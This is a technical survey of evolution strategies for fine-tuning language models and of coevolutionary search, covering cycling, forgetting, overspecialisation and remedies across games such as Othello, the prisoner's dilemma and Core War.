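Evolution strategies start from one existing model and repeatedly make small random changes to all of its parameters. Qiu and colleagues made 30 altered copies in each round, scored their answers, and combined the changes into a single update:

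θ ← θ + α(1/N)ΣZₙεₙ

Here θ is the model's parameters, εₙ the random changes in copy n, N the number of copies, and α the size of the update. Zₙ is copy n's score relative to the average, so the update moves towards changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below it. The method doesn't need to calculate gradients by working backwards through the network.

Qiu and colleagues compared this with PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning methods. Both sample answers from the model and use gradients to make the better ones more likely. The task was to reach a target number using arithmetic, such as making 40 from 2, 5 and 10 with (10 − 2) × 5. Training used 200 puzzles, and the table gives accuracy on 2,000 held-out ones. The GRPO results are for groups of 30 answers.

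| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 35.3% | 38.8% | 51.6% |
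| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies did best on every model, averaging 44% held-out accuracy, compared with 26% for PPO and 29% for GRPO. Most of the differences are too large to be due to the choice of test puzzles, but variation between training runs could still explain them. The improvement on 2,000 unseen puzzles shows that the models did not merely memorise the 200 training answers. All the puzzles were of the same kind, so the test doesn't measure transfer to other kinds of problem.

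This comparison controls for the network and the data better than any of the robot experiments do. Every method started from the same models and used the same number of training evaluations. For each model, Qiu and colleagues chose the best of four settings for PPO and for GRPO, but they used one setting throughout for evolution strategies. They think this favoured the gradient-based methods, but those methods were sensitive to their settings and might have done better with a wider search.

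The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the methods explore differently. Evolution strategies change the parameters, and each changed copy outputs its most likely word at every step, whereas PPO and GRPO keep the parameters fixed while sampling different words. Higher held-out accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean less overfitting. On the smallest model, PPO and GRPO hardly learned the task, so the advantage of evolution strategies there came from finding a better solution in the first place.

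In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give short answers, using only two questions. The reward depended on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. They then tested the model on eight new questions, with four training runs for each setting. The best average rewards were similar, at 0.919 for evolution strategies and 0.911 for GRPO, but evolution strategies gave results that varied less between runs.

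GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when it had little or no penalty for departing from the original model. The researchers did not see this behaviour with evolution strategies, which they ran without such a penalty. They suggest that evolution strategies are less prone to it because they favour parameters that still score well when changed slightly, but say this explanation needs direct evidence. Earlier work by Lehman and colleagues found that evolution strategies produced networks that were more robust to changes in their parameters, which is different from being robust to new questions.

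Eight simple questions are too few to show how the model would behave more generally, and the reward didn't depend on whether an answer was right. On the test question asking for 12 × 7, "48" would have earned the same reward as "84".

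## How coevolution can improve scores without improving solutions

Because opponents change between generations in coevolution, a candidate's score can rise even while its ability falls.

Suppose each solver and each opponent has a skill level. A solver wins 50% of its games against an equally skilled opponent, and 5 percentage points more for each skill point it has above its opponent.

| Stage | Solver's skill | Opponent's skill | Solver's score |
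|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Both sides improve equally | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Both improve, the opponent faster | 14 | 18 | 30% |
| Both get worse, the opponent faster | 8 | 4 | 70% |

The solver scores highest when its skill is lowest. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, point out that a flat score may mean that neither side is improving or that both are. The second possibility is often called the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

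### Cycling and forgetting

The table is based on the assumption that one number can describe skill. This is false in an intransitive game such as rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A.

Suppose the members of a population all play rock-paper-scissors against each other, with two points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss, and leave offspring in proportion to their scores. If 60% play rock, 30% paper and 10% scissors, the average score is 0.8 for rock, 1.5 for paper and 0.7 for scissors, so paper's share rises from 30% to 45% in one generation. The table continues the calculation over more generations.

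| Generation | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 4 | 4% | 81% | 15% |
| 8 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 12 | 13% | Below 0.1% | 87% |
| 16 | 89% | Below 0.1% | 11% |

After 16 generations, most of the population plays rock again. Every game splits two points between two players, so the population's average score is always exactly one point and the cycle does not affect it.

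These shares assume a very large population. In a population of 100, rock would fall below one copy by generation 6 and probably die out. Nothing would then beat scissors until a mutation produced rock again. This is forgetting, in which a population loses an ability that its current opponents no longer test and later has to rediscover it.

Two populations can also cycle through the same strategies. In an example from Simione and Nolfi, one population uses strategy A, which beats the other's strategy B. The second population switches to C, which beats A, and the first responds with D, which beats C. But B beats D, so the second population returns to B and the first returns to A. Each change raises the score of the population that makes it, but both end up with the strategies they started with.

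Cycles like these also occur in nature, for example among Californian lizards with three throat colours. *Experimental Evolution* describes Buskirk and colleagues' finding that such types can replace one another within a single lineage, so the latest type is not necessarily fitter than its distant ancestors.

### Winning while getting worse

Cycles of this kind are hard to detect in a complicated game. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) therefore studies three "number games", whose players are simply numbers. A player's ability can then be measured independently of its opponents and compared with its results against them.

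In the intransitive game, each player has two numbers. The game compares two players on whichever number is closer, and the higher one wins.

| Player | Numbers | Total | Beats | Deciding comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 1 | 3 | B | First number, 2 against 1 |
| B | 1 and 3 | 4 | C | Second number, 3 against 2 |
| C | 4 and 2 | 6 | A | Second number, 2 against 1 |

If B replaces C and A then replaces B, each new player beats the one before it. But the total falls from 6 to 3, and A is worse than C on both numbers.

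Such setbacks need not prevent long-run progress. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals analysed an algorithm that makes a small random change to a single player and keeps the change if the new player beats the old one. In this game, a winning change always raises the number that changes less, while the other number is as likely to fall as to rise. Over many steps, the larger changes tend to cancel out and the smaller gains add up. The expected gain after n steps is proportional to n, while the random variation grows only as √n.

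Funes and Pujals also proved that the result depends on the game. In a perfectly balanced game, the winning changes have no average direction, so the player wanders at random, even if each new player must beat all of the last N players. In other games, the average direction leads to players that nearly always lose to their own ancestors.

### Loss of gradient and overspecialisation

Evolution can also stall in a game without cycles. Suppose each player is a single number and the higher number wins. If the solvers are 12, 15 and 18 and the opponents are 40, 45 and 50, every solver scores zero and every opponent wins all its games. A solver that improves from 18 to 25 still scores zero, so selection doesn't favour it. Watson and Pollack call this loss of gradient. Both populations then change at random, and if most mutations are harmful, both get worse.

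A more detailed score can prevent this. If solvers also earned credit for losing by less, 25 would score higher than 18. In *The Road to Everywhere*, Miconi (2007) reports that he never encountered loss of gradient in his experiments with simulated creatures, because their scores were graded instead of recording only wins and losses.

Overspecialisation occurs when the current opponents test only part of a task. Suppose a candidate consists of two numbers and passes a test if each is at least as high as the test's corresponding number. If the current tests are (5, 0), (6, 0) and (7, 0), they check only the first number.

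| Candidate | Current tests passed | Passed out of all 100 tests with numbers from 0 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 3 of 3 | 9 |
| (6, 6) | 2 of 3 | 49 |

Selection favours (8, 0), although (6, 6) passes more than five times as many of the possible tests. Once (8, 0) has taken over, the population fails even the test (0, 1). The tests may then shift to the second number, and the candidates may lose their gains on the first while improving on the second. Watson and Pollack found that strategies with several dimensions could cause this kind of oscillation without any intransitive results.

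### Parts that suit too many partners

In cooperative coevolution, separate populations supply the parts of a solution, and each part's score depends on the other parts it is tested with. Suppose one population contains three engines and another three gearboxes. The table shows how well each engine works with each gearbox.

| Engine | With gearbox 1 | With gearbox 2 | With gearbox 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
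| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 4.3 |

The best team is engine 1 with gearbox 1, but engine 1 has the lowest average score of the engines because it fails with the other gearboxes. Gearbox 1 has the lowest average of the gearboxes for the same reason. If all the parts start equally common and reproduce in proportion to their average scores, the shares of engine 1 and gearbox 1 each fall from 33% to 12% in three generations. As each becomes rarer, the other's average falls further. Eventually engine 3 and gearbox 3 take over, and a new copy of engine 1 would score zero with the gearboxes that remain.

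Scoring each part by its best result with several partners would favour engine 1 if gearbox 1 was among them. This takes more trials, and a small sample could miss gearbox 1 once it became rare. Miconi cites experiments by Wiegand and colleagues in which the choice of partners affected the outcome unpredictably. He suggests that evolving whole teams may be more efficient, since a team's score does not depend on which partners are common.

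### Local, historical and global progress

Miconi distinguishes three kinds of progress by the opponents used to compare new individuals with their ancestors.

| Kind of progress | New individuals do better than their ancestors against |
|---|---|
| Local | Current opponents |
| Historical | All opponents met so far |
| Global | All possible opponents |

Selection directly favours only local progress. Historical progress is stronger evidence of improvement, but it can still occur while a population gets worse overall. Suppose a game has seven strategies, and a search finds A, then B, then C, but never D, E, F or G.

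| Strategy | Ancestors beaten | Strategies beaten among D, E, F and G | Total wins against the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 4 | 4 |
| B | A | 2 | 3 |
| C | A and B | 0 | 2 |

C beats all its ancestors but does worst overall. This could happen if A and B shared a weakness that the other strategies didn't have, and C lost useful abilities as it evolved to exploit that weakness.

Researchers can measure historical progress by testing new individuals against opponents from earlier generations. They can't test global progress fully without trying every possible opponent, so *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) estimates it with opponents from separate evolutionary runs. The paper also treats results against opponents from later generations as an indication of global progress.

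These tests often use only the best individual from each generation. Bader-Natal and Pollack argue in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* that this hides failures in the rest of the population and makes the results depend on how the researcher defines "best". They instead play every individual in one population against every individual in the other and compare the average results between generations. In a test on the intransitive number game, their measure closely followed the players' actual ability.

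### Halls of fame

Rosin and Belew introduced the hall of fame in 1997 as a remedy for forgetting. After each generation, the algorithm stores a copy of the best individual, and later candidates play against these former champions. In rock-paper-scissors, if the hall contains equal numbers of all three moves, every move has the same average score against it, so selection against the hall no longer drives the population to cycle through them.

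Playing every past champion takes more games as the hall of fame grows. With 100 candidates per generation and one new champion each time, 500 generations would take about 12.5 million games. Playing each candidate against ten randomly chosen champions reduces this to 500,000, but once the hall of fame contains 500 champions, a candidate has only a 2% chance of facing any particular one.

A hall of fame can also become too repetitive. Each new champion makes up a smaller share of it, so the search gradually becomes more like ordinary evolution with a fixed set of cases, which candidates can overfit. In one robotics experiment that Miconi describes, individuals evolved with a hall of fame were better at beating their ancestors but sometimes lost to individuals evolved without one.

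*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* describes how to make the hall of fame more varied by letting ten separate populations contribute to it. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) also compares candidates with individuals kept from earlier generations, but uses cautious rules for replacing them so that noisy results don't cause unnecessary changes.

### Sharing rewards and limiting opponents

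Competitive fitness sharing, which Rosin and Belew studied alongside the hall of fame, rewards candidates for beating opponents that few others beat. Each opponent is worth one point, divided equally among the candidates that beat it. This helps prevent overspecialisation by preserving unusual abilities.

In the two-number example, suppose the population has nine copies of (8, 0) and one of (6, 6), and a fourth test, (0, 4), has appeared. Both kinds pass three of the four tests, so they tie under ordinary scoring. With sharing, (6, 6) gets the whole point for (0, 4) because no other candidate passes it. It scores 1.2, while each copy of (8, 0) scores about 0.31. But sharing can't help if no current test checks the second number, or if no candidate passes a test that does.

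Making opponents less aggressive is a remedy for loss of gradient. Instead of giving opponents the highest score for winning every game, the algorithm can give it for winning, say, 75% of them. If w is the share of games that an opponent wins, one suitable score is:

2(w/0.75) − (w/0.75)²

An opponent that wins 75% of its games scores 1, while one that wins all of them scores 0.89. In the one-number example, an opponent of 16 would beat two of the three solvers and score 0.99, so selection would favour it over 40, 45 or 50. The solver of 18 would then win a game, which would distinguish it from the other two.

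This rule is better at preventing the problem than at fixing it. If every opponent and all its likely mutants are far too strong for the solvers to beat, they all score 0.89 and selection still can't favour any of them. The rule can also hold back strong opponents when the solvers are ready for them.

### Testing improvements on other opponents

Simione and Nolfi designed their Generalist algorithm to reject changes that bring only local progress. It keeps 80 individuals in each of two populations, such as predators and prey. It sorts the 80 opponents into ten groups according to which individuals do well against them, and chooses the best opponent from each group. Ten individuals then evolve against those ten opponents for 100 generations.

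At the end, the algorithm scores the ten evolved individuals and the original 80 against all 80 opponents, giving more weight to results against strong ones. It keeps the best 80, so it is likely to discard an individual that improved against the ten chosen opponents but got worse against the others.

The other 70 opponents act as a validation set. This helps prevent overspecialisation without storing old champions, but it can't protect an ability that none of the 80 opponents tests. In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, a version of this algorithm did better than three methods that used archives of past opponents.

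The follow-up work by Chong and colleagues uses random opponents, which avoids any dependence on the current population. However, Simione and Nolfi point out that random opponents don't get stronger during the search, so they may not prepare a strategy to face strong ones.

### Archives and their guarantees

Some archives keep a test if it separates candidates, even if it is a weak opponent. Miconi describes one such method, Edwin de Jong's Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive, which stores both candidates and tests. The archive adds a new candidate if no stored candidate passes every test that the new one passes. It then adds any new test that a newly accepted candidate passes and all earlier stored candidates fail.

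Suppose the archive contains the candidate (8, 0) and the tests (5, 0), (6, 0) and (7, 0). The search now produces the candidate (6, 6) and the test (0, 4). Because (6, 6) passes the new test and (8, 0) fails it, the archive accepts (6, 6) and then (0, 4). From then on, the test prevents the overspecialised candidate (8, 0) from displacing (6, 6). If (6, 6) had arrived without that test, the archive would have rejected it, because (8, 0) also passes the only two tests that (6, 6) passes.

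This method relies on Pareto dominance. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The archive can become very large because many candidates beat some opponent that others don't. Miconi cites experiments by Ficici and Pollack in which more than 75% of the strategies explored were undominated. Simione and Nolfi add that Pareto methods work only if the outcome of each contest is certain.

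MaxSolve, another of de Jong's methods, limits the archive's size and favours candidates that pass the most tests. It guarantees historical progress, meaning that it never loses progress on the tests seen so far. With the original three tests and room for only one candidate, it would keep (8, 0) and discard (6, 6). De Jong replied to this kind of objection by arguing that a search will eventually find the better candidate again if it runs long enough. Miconi accepts this but notes that the search may first have to explore much of the space of possible opponents.

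A stronger guarantee depends on how the search defines a solution. According to Miconi, Ficici proved that the highest average score is an unreliable definition even if the search keeps a record of everything. In the seven-strategy example, C has the best average among A, B and C, but A has the best average once the search has encountered all seven. The search would then have to go back to A, which it had already replaced as champion.

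Ficici also proved that this can't happen if the solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a strategy against which no other strategy scores higher than the strategy scores against itself. Pareto dominance gives a similar guarantee under certain conditions. Both guarantees require the search to keep every strategy it has found and compare each new one with all of them, which takes almost 500,000 pairings for 1,000 strategies. Neither guarantee covers how soon the search will find a good strategy.

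A Nash equilibrium may not be what the user wants either. It often has to be a random mixture of strategies, such as playing rock, paper and scissors each a third of the time. Against an opponent who always plays rock, this mixture only breaks even on average, whereas always playing paper would win every game.

### From small models to larger problems

These models show how each failure can arise, but not how common it is. The examples use a few strategies with known results, chosen to isolate one cause. A large game could contain many small cycles that don't prevent overall progress, or a cycle too long for an experiment to reveal.

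Funes and Pujals argue that perfectly balanced games are so rare among all possible games that aimless wandering should almost never occur. But their proofs concern number games in which every player faces the same pattern of wins and losses. Real games may lack this property, and people may design them to be balanced, as rock-paper-scissors is. Miconi's experience with graded scores also comes from particular tasks, so it doesn't show how often other searches lose their gradient.

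## Coevolved strategies against opponents they never met

Researchers test whether coevolution has produced real ability in a full game by playing the finished strategy against opponents that had no part in its evolution. Those opponents can be random, strong, or trained to beat that particular strategy. A strategy that does well against one kind may do badly against another.

### Cooperators that rarely win

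Chong and colleagues, who derived the Chebyshev bound for sampled opponents, followed coevolution from start to finish in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each generation, ten parent strategies produced ten mutated copies. All 20 played each other in games of 150 rounds, and the ten with the highest total payoffs became the next parents. The researchers ran 30 searches of 300 generations for each version of the game.

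There are only 32 possible strategies with two choices and 59,049 with three, so they could play the best strategy from each search against every possible opponent. The table shows the averages.

| Version | Measure | At the start | After 300 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | Games won | 51.8% | 18.5% |
| Two choices | Payoff per round | 3.06 | 2.81 |
| Three choices | Games won | 59.5% | 52.0% |
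| Three choices | Payoff per round | 2.87 | 2.85 |

In the two-choice game, coevolution made the strategies much worse at winning, although each search was long enough to try all 32 strategies many times. The changes in the three-choice game are small enough to be due to chance.

Chong and colleagues blame naive cooperators, which cooperate whatever the opponent does. Once everyone in a population cooperates, all strategies earn the same payoff, so selection doesn't favour strategies that would retaliate against a defector, and naive cooperators can spread by chance. Naive cooperators make up 12.5% of all two-choice strategies but only about 1% of three-choice ones. A naive cooperator never wins a game, because its opponent always earns at least as much as it does.

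The share of games won fell partly because ties don't count as wins, and two strategies that cooperate throughout a game will tie. The average payoff fell much less.

### A set of strong opponents

Many of the possible strategies are poor, and a player in a tournament would rarely meet them. Chong and colleagues therefore built a second test set of 20 strong strategies. To find each one, they drew 10,000 random strategies, played them all against each other and kept the one with the highest total payoff.

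A coevolutionary search could produce at most 6,000 strategies, so each test opponent had outscored more rivals than any coevolved strategy had met. The researchers drew a new sample for each opponent because the top 20 from a single sample might share a weakness, and a strategy that exploited it would look better than it was.

In the three-choice game, the coevolved strategies won fewer games against the strong set than against all possible strategies. Most strategies that are easy to exploit earn low payoffs, so few of them get into the strong set. The best strategies from large samples also tended to return cooperation, which leads to ties.

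However, the coevolved strategies earned higher payoffs against opponents chosen from samples of 10,000 than against those chosen from samples of 50 or 100, because the better opponents cooperated instead of trying to exploit them. A stronger set of opponents can therefore raise payoffs while lowering another measure of success.

In the four-choice game, however, where each test opponent was the best of a million random strategies, the coevolved strategies did poorly on both measures. Chong and colleagues attribute this partly to coevolution producing less cooperative strategies when there are more choices.

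### Diversity and specialists

A population might contain several strategies that each beat different opponents. To test this, Chong and colleagues took the three best strategies in each population and calculated how often at least one of them would win. In the three-choice game, at least one of the three would win 77.7% of the time at the start, compared with 59.5% for the best strategy alone. After 300 generations, the figures were 55.7% and 52.0%. The three best strategies had probably become so similar that the second and third added little.

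*Relationship between generalization and diversity in coevolutionary learning* (2009), by the same researchers, tested several ways of keeping the population diverse. Diversity did not necessarily produce individual strategies that generalised well. But when the population split into specialists that beat different opponents, the population as a whole could do significantly better than any single strategy.

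A player gains this benefit only if it can choose the right specialist for each opponent. The three-strategy calculation assumed that it always chose correctly. In a real game, the player would have to recognise the opponent from its early moves, and it might fall behind before it did.

### Random opponents during the search

In 2012, Chong and colleagues evaluated strategies against random opponents instead of other members of the population. In every generation, they drew a new sample of opponents and used each strategy's share of wins against it as its fitness. They tried this on the three-choice prisoner's dilemma and Othello.

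In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. If you trap a line of your opponent's discs between two of your own, they flip to your colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Each evolved player was a set of 64 weights, one for each square. To score a position, it added the weights of the squares it held and subtracted the weights of the squares its opponent held. It tried every legal move and picked the one that led to the highest-scoring position, without looking further ahead.

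The table shows the share of games the final strategies won, averaged over 30 searches for each setting. Their opponents were all possible strategies in the prisoner's dilemma and 50,000 random players in Othello.

| Opponents used for fitness | Prisoner's dilemma | Othello, playing black | Othello, playing white |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 members of the population | 87.3% | 74.5% | 75.8% |
| 50 random | 90.0% | 82.2% | 81.8% |
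| 500 random | 90.9% | 87.5% | 86.0% |
| 1,000 random | 90.8% | 89.0% | 87.3% |
| 10,000 random | 90.9% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| 50,000 random | 90.9% | 90.6% | 89.3% |

The top two rows are the fairest comparison, because both methods played 50 games per strategy in each generation. Random opponents gave better results, by six to eight percentage points in Othello, and more reliable ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst coevolutionary search ended with a strategy that won 55.3% of its games, compared with 88.9% for the worst search with 50 random opponents.

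The coevolved strategies won far more games here than in the 2008 experiments, most likely because these searches selected for wins, while the earlier ones selected for total payoff.

When prisoner's dilemma strategies were selected for wins with larger samples, the final strategies always or nearly always defected. Always defecting is the best possible strategy on this measure, because it beats any player who ever cooperates, even partially. The search generalised almost perfectly, but to a goal that many users would not want, because two players who always defect earn one point each per round, while two cooperators earn four each.

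### Why random training suits a random test

Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, try to explain why a method as simple as random sampling beat coevolution at Othello. They point out that its fitness score and the final test both measure the average result against random players, though the fitness score uses a smaller sample. Coevolution instead selects players that beat the current population.

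The difference matters because strong players are rare among random ones. Jaśkowski and colleagues generated 500,000 random Othello players and tested each against other random players, and none scored 80% or more.

Suppose 95% of random players are weak and 5% are strong. Player A beats 90% of the weak ones and 20% of the strong ones, so it wins 86.5% of its games on average. Player B beats 85% of the weak ones and 60% of the strong ones, for an average of 83.75%. Selection based on average results against random players favours A, although B wins three times as often against strong opponents.

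To test this in practice, the researchers compared five methods using the same kind of 64-weight player. They ran 120 searches with each method, and each search used a million games. In the two-population methods, the second population is made up of opponents, which score highly if different players get different results against them. The final players from each method played against random players and then against the final players from the other four methods. A draw counted as half a win.

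| Opponents used for fitness | Score against random players | Score against players from the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Random players only | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Second population and random players | 86.4% | 51.3% |
| Own population and random players | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| Own population only | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Second population only | 80.0% | 46.2% |

Players trained only on random opponents tied for first on the random test but came second from last in head-to-head play. The method that did best head to head came third on the random test. A breakdown by opponent strength fits the example of players A and B. Players trained only on random opponents did better against weak players than those trained on a mixture of random opponents and their own population, but they fell behind once the opponent was strong enough to score about 68% against random players.

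Most of the players in the head-to-head contest came from coevolutionary methods, so the ranking could differ against opponents produced in other ways. The breakdown doesn't cover opponents as strong as the evolved players, because random sampling produced too few of them.

Adding random players improved both kinds of coevolution on both measures. Jaśkowski and colleagues found this puzzling, since most random players are too weak to challenge a player that has evolved for many generations. They suggest that random opponents may prevent forgetting, but they did not test this. In the prisoner's dilemma, Chong and colleagues had found no benefit from mixing the two kinds of score. However, they measured only average performance against all possible strategies, which could hide a gain against the strong ones.

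### Coevolution and self-play learning

Szubert, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2013), in *On Scalability, Generalization, and Hybridization of Coevolutionary Learning*, used a more powerful kind of Othello player, which evaluates groups of squares instead of single squares. Each square is black, white or empty, so a group of six squares can have 3⁶, or 729, patterns. The player stores a separate weight for every pattern in each group. To evaluate a board, it adds up the weights of the patterns it finds across all eight rotations and reflections. The players ranged from seven groups of four squares, with 567 weights, to 12 groups of six, with 8,748.

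The researchers compared evolution with self-play learning, in which a player plays against itself. After each move, the player adjusts its weights to bring its estimate for the previous position closer to its estimate for the new one. At the end of the game, it uses the actual result instead of an estimate. These adjustments can correct thousands of weights in a consistent direction, whereas mutation changes them at random.

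They also tried two combinations, in which evolution chose the groups of squares and self-play learning set the weights. One combination scored players against the rest of the population, and the other against a fixed, human-designed program. Each method had 24 searches of three million games each. The table covers the largest players.

| Method | Opponents used for fitness | Score against the fixed program | Rank of these four in head-to-head play |
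|---|---|---|---|
| Coevolution with self-play learning | Own population | 65% to 70% | 1 |
| Evolution with self-play learning | The fixed program | About 80% | 2 |
| Self-play learning alone | None | 65% to 70% | 3 |
| Evolution alone | The fixed program | Similar to self-play learning | 4 |

Players produced by evolution alone did as well against the fixed program as those trained by self-play, but they won only about 10% of their games against players from the other methods. They had overfitted to a single opponent. The fixed program made some random moves, which varied the positions but evidently did not vary the play enough to prevent this.

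How well coevolution worked alone depended heavily on the number of weights. With 567 weights, it eventually did about as well against the fixed program as self-play learning did, but with 8,748 it hardly improved during the whole search. Szubert and colleagues think random mutation can't search so many weights efficiently. Coevolution was therefore useful for supplying opponents but needed a better way to improve the players.

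The researchers also entered their players in tournaments with 14 leading programs from an online Othello league. Coevolution with self-play learning scored about five to ten percentage points higher than the combination trained on the fixed program, and it won tournaments much more often. This is stronger evidence than the head-to-head results because the league programs came from outside the experiment.

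The league ranked programs by their results against the same fixed program. One of the players trained on that program scored 87.1% against it and took first place, but did much worse in direct games against other league programs and coevolved players.

### Predator and prey robots

Simione and Nolfi tested their Generalist algorithm on simulated predator and prey robots with neural network controllers. Predators scored more the faster they caught the prey, and prey scored more the longer they escaped. The algorithm evolves ten robots against ten chosen opponents, then discards the robots that do badly against all 80 opponents.

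When the algorithm makes this choice, it weights each result by multiplying it by the opponent's own average score. Suppose a weak prey robot averages 0.2 and a strong one 0.8. Predator A scores 0.9 against the weak one and 0.3 against the strong one, while predator B scores 0.5 against both. A has the higher unweighted average, 0.6 compared with 0.5. After weighting, A gets 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42 and B gets 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50, so the algorithm prefers B.

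The two sides take turns evolving, and each faces fixed opponents for 500 generations before they swap. The standard experiment had 1,500 phases of 100 generations, or 150,000 in all. For comparison, Simione and Nolfi ran a simplified version with plain averages and less varied opponents. They also ran an ordinary coevolutionary algorithm in which every robot evolved against all 80 opponents.

To test for progress, they used a master tournament, playing robots from different stages of the search against opponents from earlier and later generations. Prey from generation 100,000, for example, are new opponents for a predator from generation 50,000. Later predators should do better against prey from every stage if the population is making steady progress, whereas if it is cycling, predators' results against any one group of prey should rise and fall over the generations.

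Simione and Nolfi report that their method produced global progress over many generations, which they say no earlier experiment with predator and prey robots had achieved. They also report that varied opponents and extra credit for doing well against difficult ones sped up this progress. The robots' behaviour became more complex, although performance sometimes improved without added complexity.

A master tournament is limited as a test of global progress because all the prey come from the same search, and the later ones evolved in response to the earlier predators. The predators could share a weakness that no prey in that search ever exploited. The 2025 study *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* reduced this problem by using opponents from separate searches. In that study, a version of the Generalist algorithm beat the archive methods.

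### Programs that fight for memory

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. The memory is a ring of cells, typically 8,000, each holding one instruction. The computer runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including another warrior's code. Some warriors scatter lethal instructions through the memory, some make many copies of themselves, and some search for the enemy before attacking.

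*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify warriors. At each step of a fight, the surviving warriors split a fixed amount of credit equally, so a warrior scores more the longer it survives and the sooner its rivals die. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, the survivor scores 1.5 and the other 0.5. If both survive to the end, they score 1 each.

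The search sorts warriors into a grid by how much memory they use and how many threads they run (separate points at which the computer is carrying out their code). A new warrior competes only with the current best in its cell. When the researchers put all the warriors into one cell, the search found significantly weaker warriors, especially in later rounds. Diversity therefore helped the search find warriors that beat their current opponents, but this comparison didn't measure whether it helped against new ones.

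In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues took 294 warriors written by people and ran a separate search, without coevolution, to beat each one. Between them, the evolved warriors could beat 89.1% of the human-written warriors and beat or tie 96.3%. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average, so most had learned little beyond how to beat one opponent.

The 96.3% figure, like the three-strategy calculation for the prisoner's dilemma, assumes that somebody picks the right specialist for each opponent. A player who didn't know the opponent in advance would get something closer to the 27.9%.

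### Training against past champions

In the second experiment, each search started with one human-written warrior and evolved a program to beat it. Each later round evolved a program to beat the earlier ones. Kumar and colleagues varied how many previous champions each new warrior had to face. They ran 96 searches from different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors.

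This tests transfer as well as generalisation, because people wrote all the test opponents, whereas each search produced all its own opponents except the human warrior it started with.

On average, the champions beat or tied a larger share of human warriors as the rounds went on. The share rose whether each new warrior faced only the latest champion or a longer history, so the improvement didn't require a long history. Later champions had also benefited from more search, because each round began with all the earlier champions. Comparing early and late rounds therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing the opponents.

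The evidence that a longer history reduces cycling is clearer. Kumar and colleagues counted intransitive cycles, in which one champion beat a second, the second beat a third and the third beat the first. Increasing the history from one previous champion to ten reduced these cycles by 77%.

One evolved warrior beat or tied with 268 of the 317 human warriors (84.54%), and 14 of those were ties. The researchers picked it as a strong example after seeing its results, so it doesn't represent the average, and its score is probably a little too high. The score also isn't directly comparable with the 27.9%, which is an average over many warriors against a different set of opponents.

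Separate searches also tended to produce warriors with increasingly similar results against the human opponents, although their code remained just as varied. This suggests that different searches move towards a general approach that works against many opponents. The tendency was weak, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many searches.

Testing a warrior against 317 opponents takes a lot of computation. Kumar and colleagues tried using a linear model to predict, from a warrior's code alone, the share of opponents it would beat or tie. The best version had an R² of 0.46 on warriors that were not used to fit it. That may be accurate enough to discard weak candidates before a full test, but not to replace the test.

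### Opponents trained to exploit one program

The tests so far did not search for the opponent that a strategy handles worst. Researchers have run such searches against Go programs that learned by playing against themselves and became stronger than the best human players. These programs used gradient-based learning instead of evolution, but in self-play, as in coevolution, a program improves against the opponents that arise during training and may never face the one that would expose its weakness.

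The researchers kept the strong program fixed and trained a second program only to beat it. The second program learned to create unusual positions that the strong one misjudged, and it won most of their games. It was generally weak at Go, and amateurs could beat it. This is an extreme case of intransitivity, since the strong program could easily beat those same amateurs.

One defence is to train the strong program on the games it lost. In work up to 2024, this helped against the original attacks, but researchers could still train new attackers that beat the retrained programs. Good results against an old attack are therefore weak evidence that a defence works, and a fair test requires a new attacker trained after the defence is complete.

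### What each kind of opponent measures

The different opponents are not just easier or harder versions of the same test. Each estimates something different.

| Opponents | What the result estimates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random strategies | The average over all the strategies sampled | Weakness against rare, strong opponents |
| Experts or selected strong strategies | Performance against skilled opponents of similar kinds | Styles of play that the set doesn't contain |
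| Players from other methods | Strength relative to those methods | Weaknesses that all the methods share |
| Earlier and later generations | Progress beyond the current opponents | Strategies that the search never found |
| An opponent trained to exploit the strategy | An upper limit on its worst-case score | Weaknesses that the attacker failed to find |

How useful a set of random opponents is depends on how they are generated. In Othello, any 64 weights produce a player that can finish a game, even if it plays badly. In Core War, most random code doesn't work at all, so almost any functioning warrior could beat it, and a high average score against it would show very little. The human-written warriors are a much better test.

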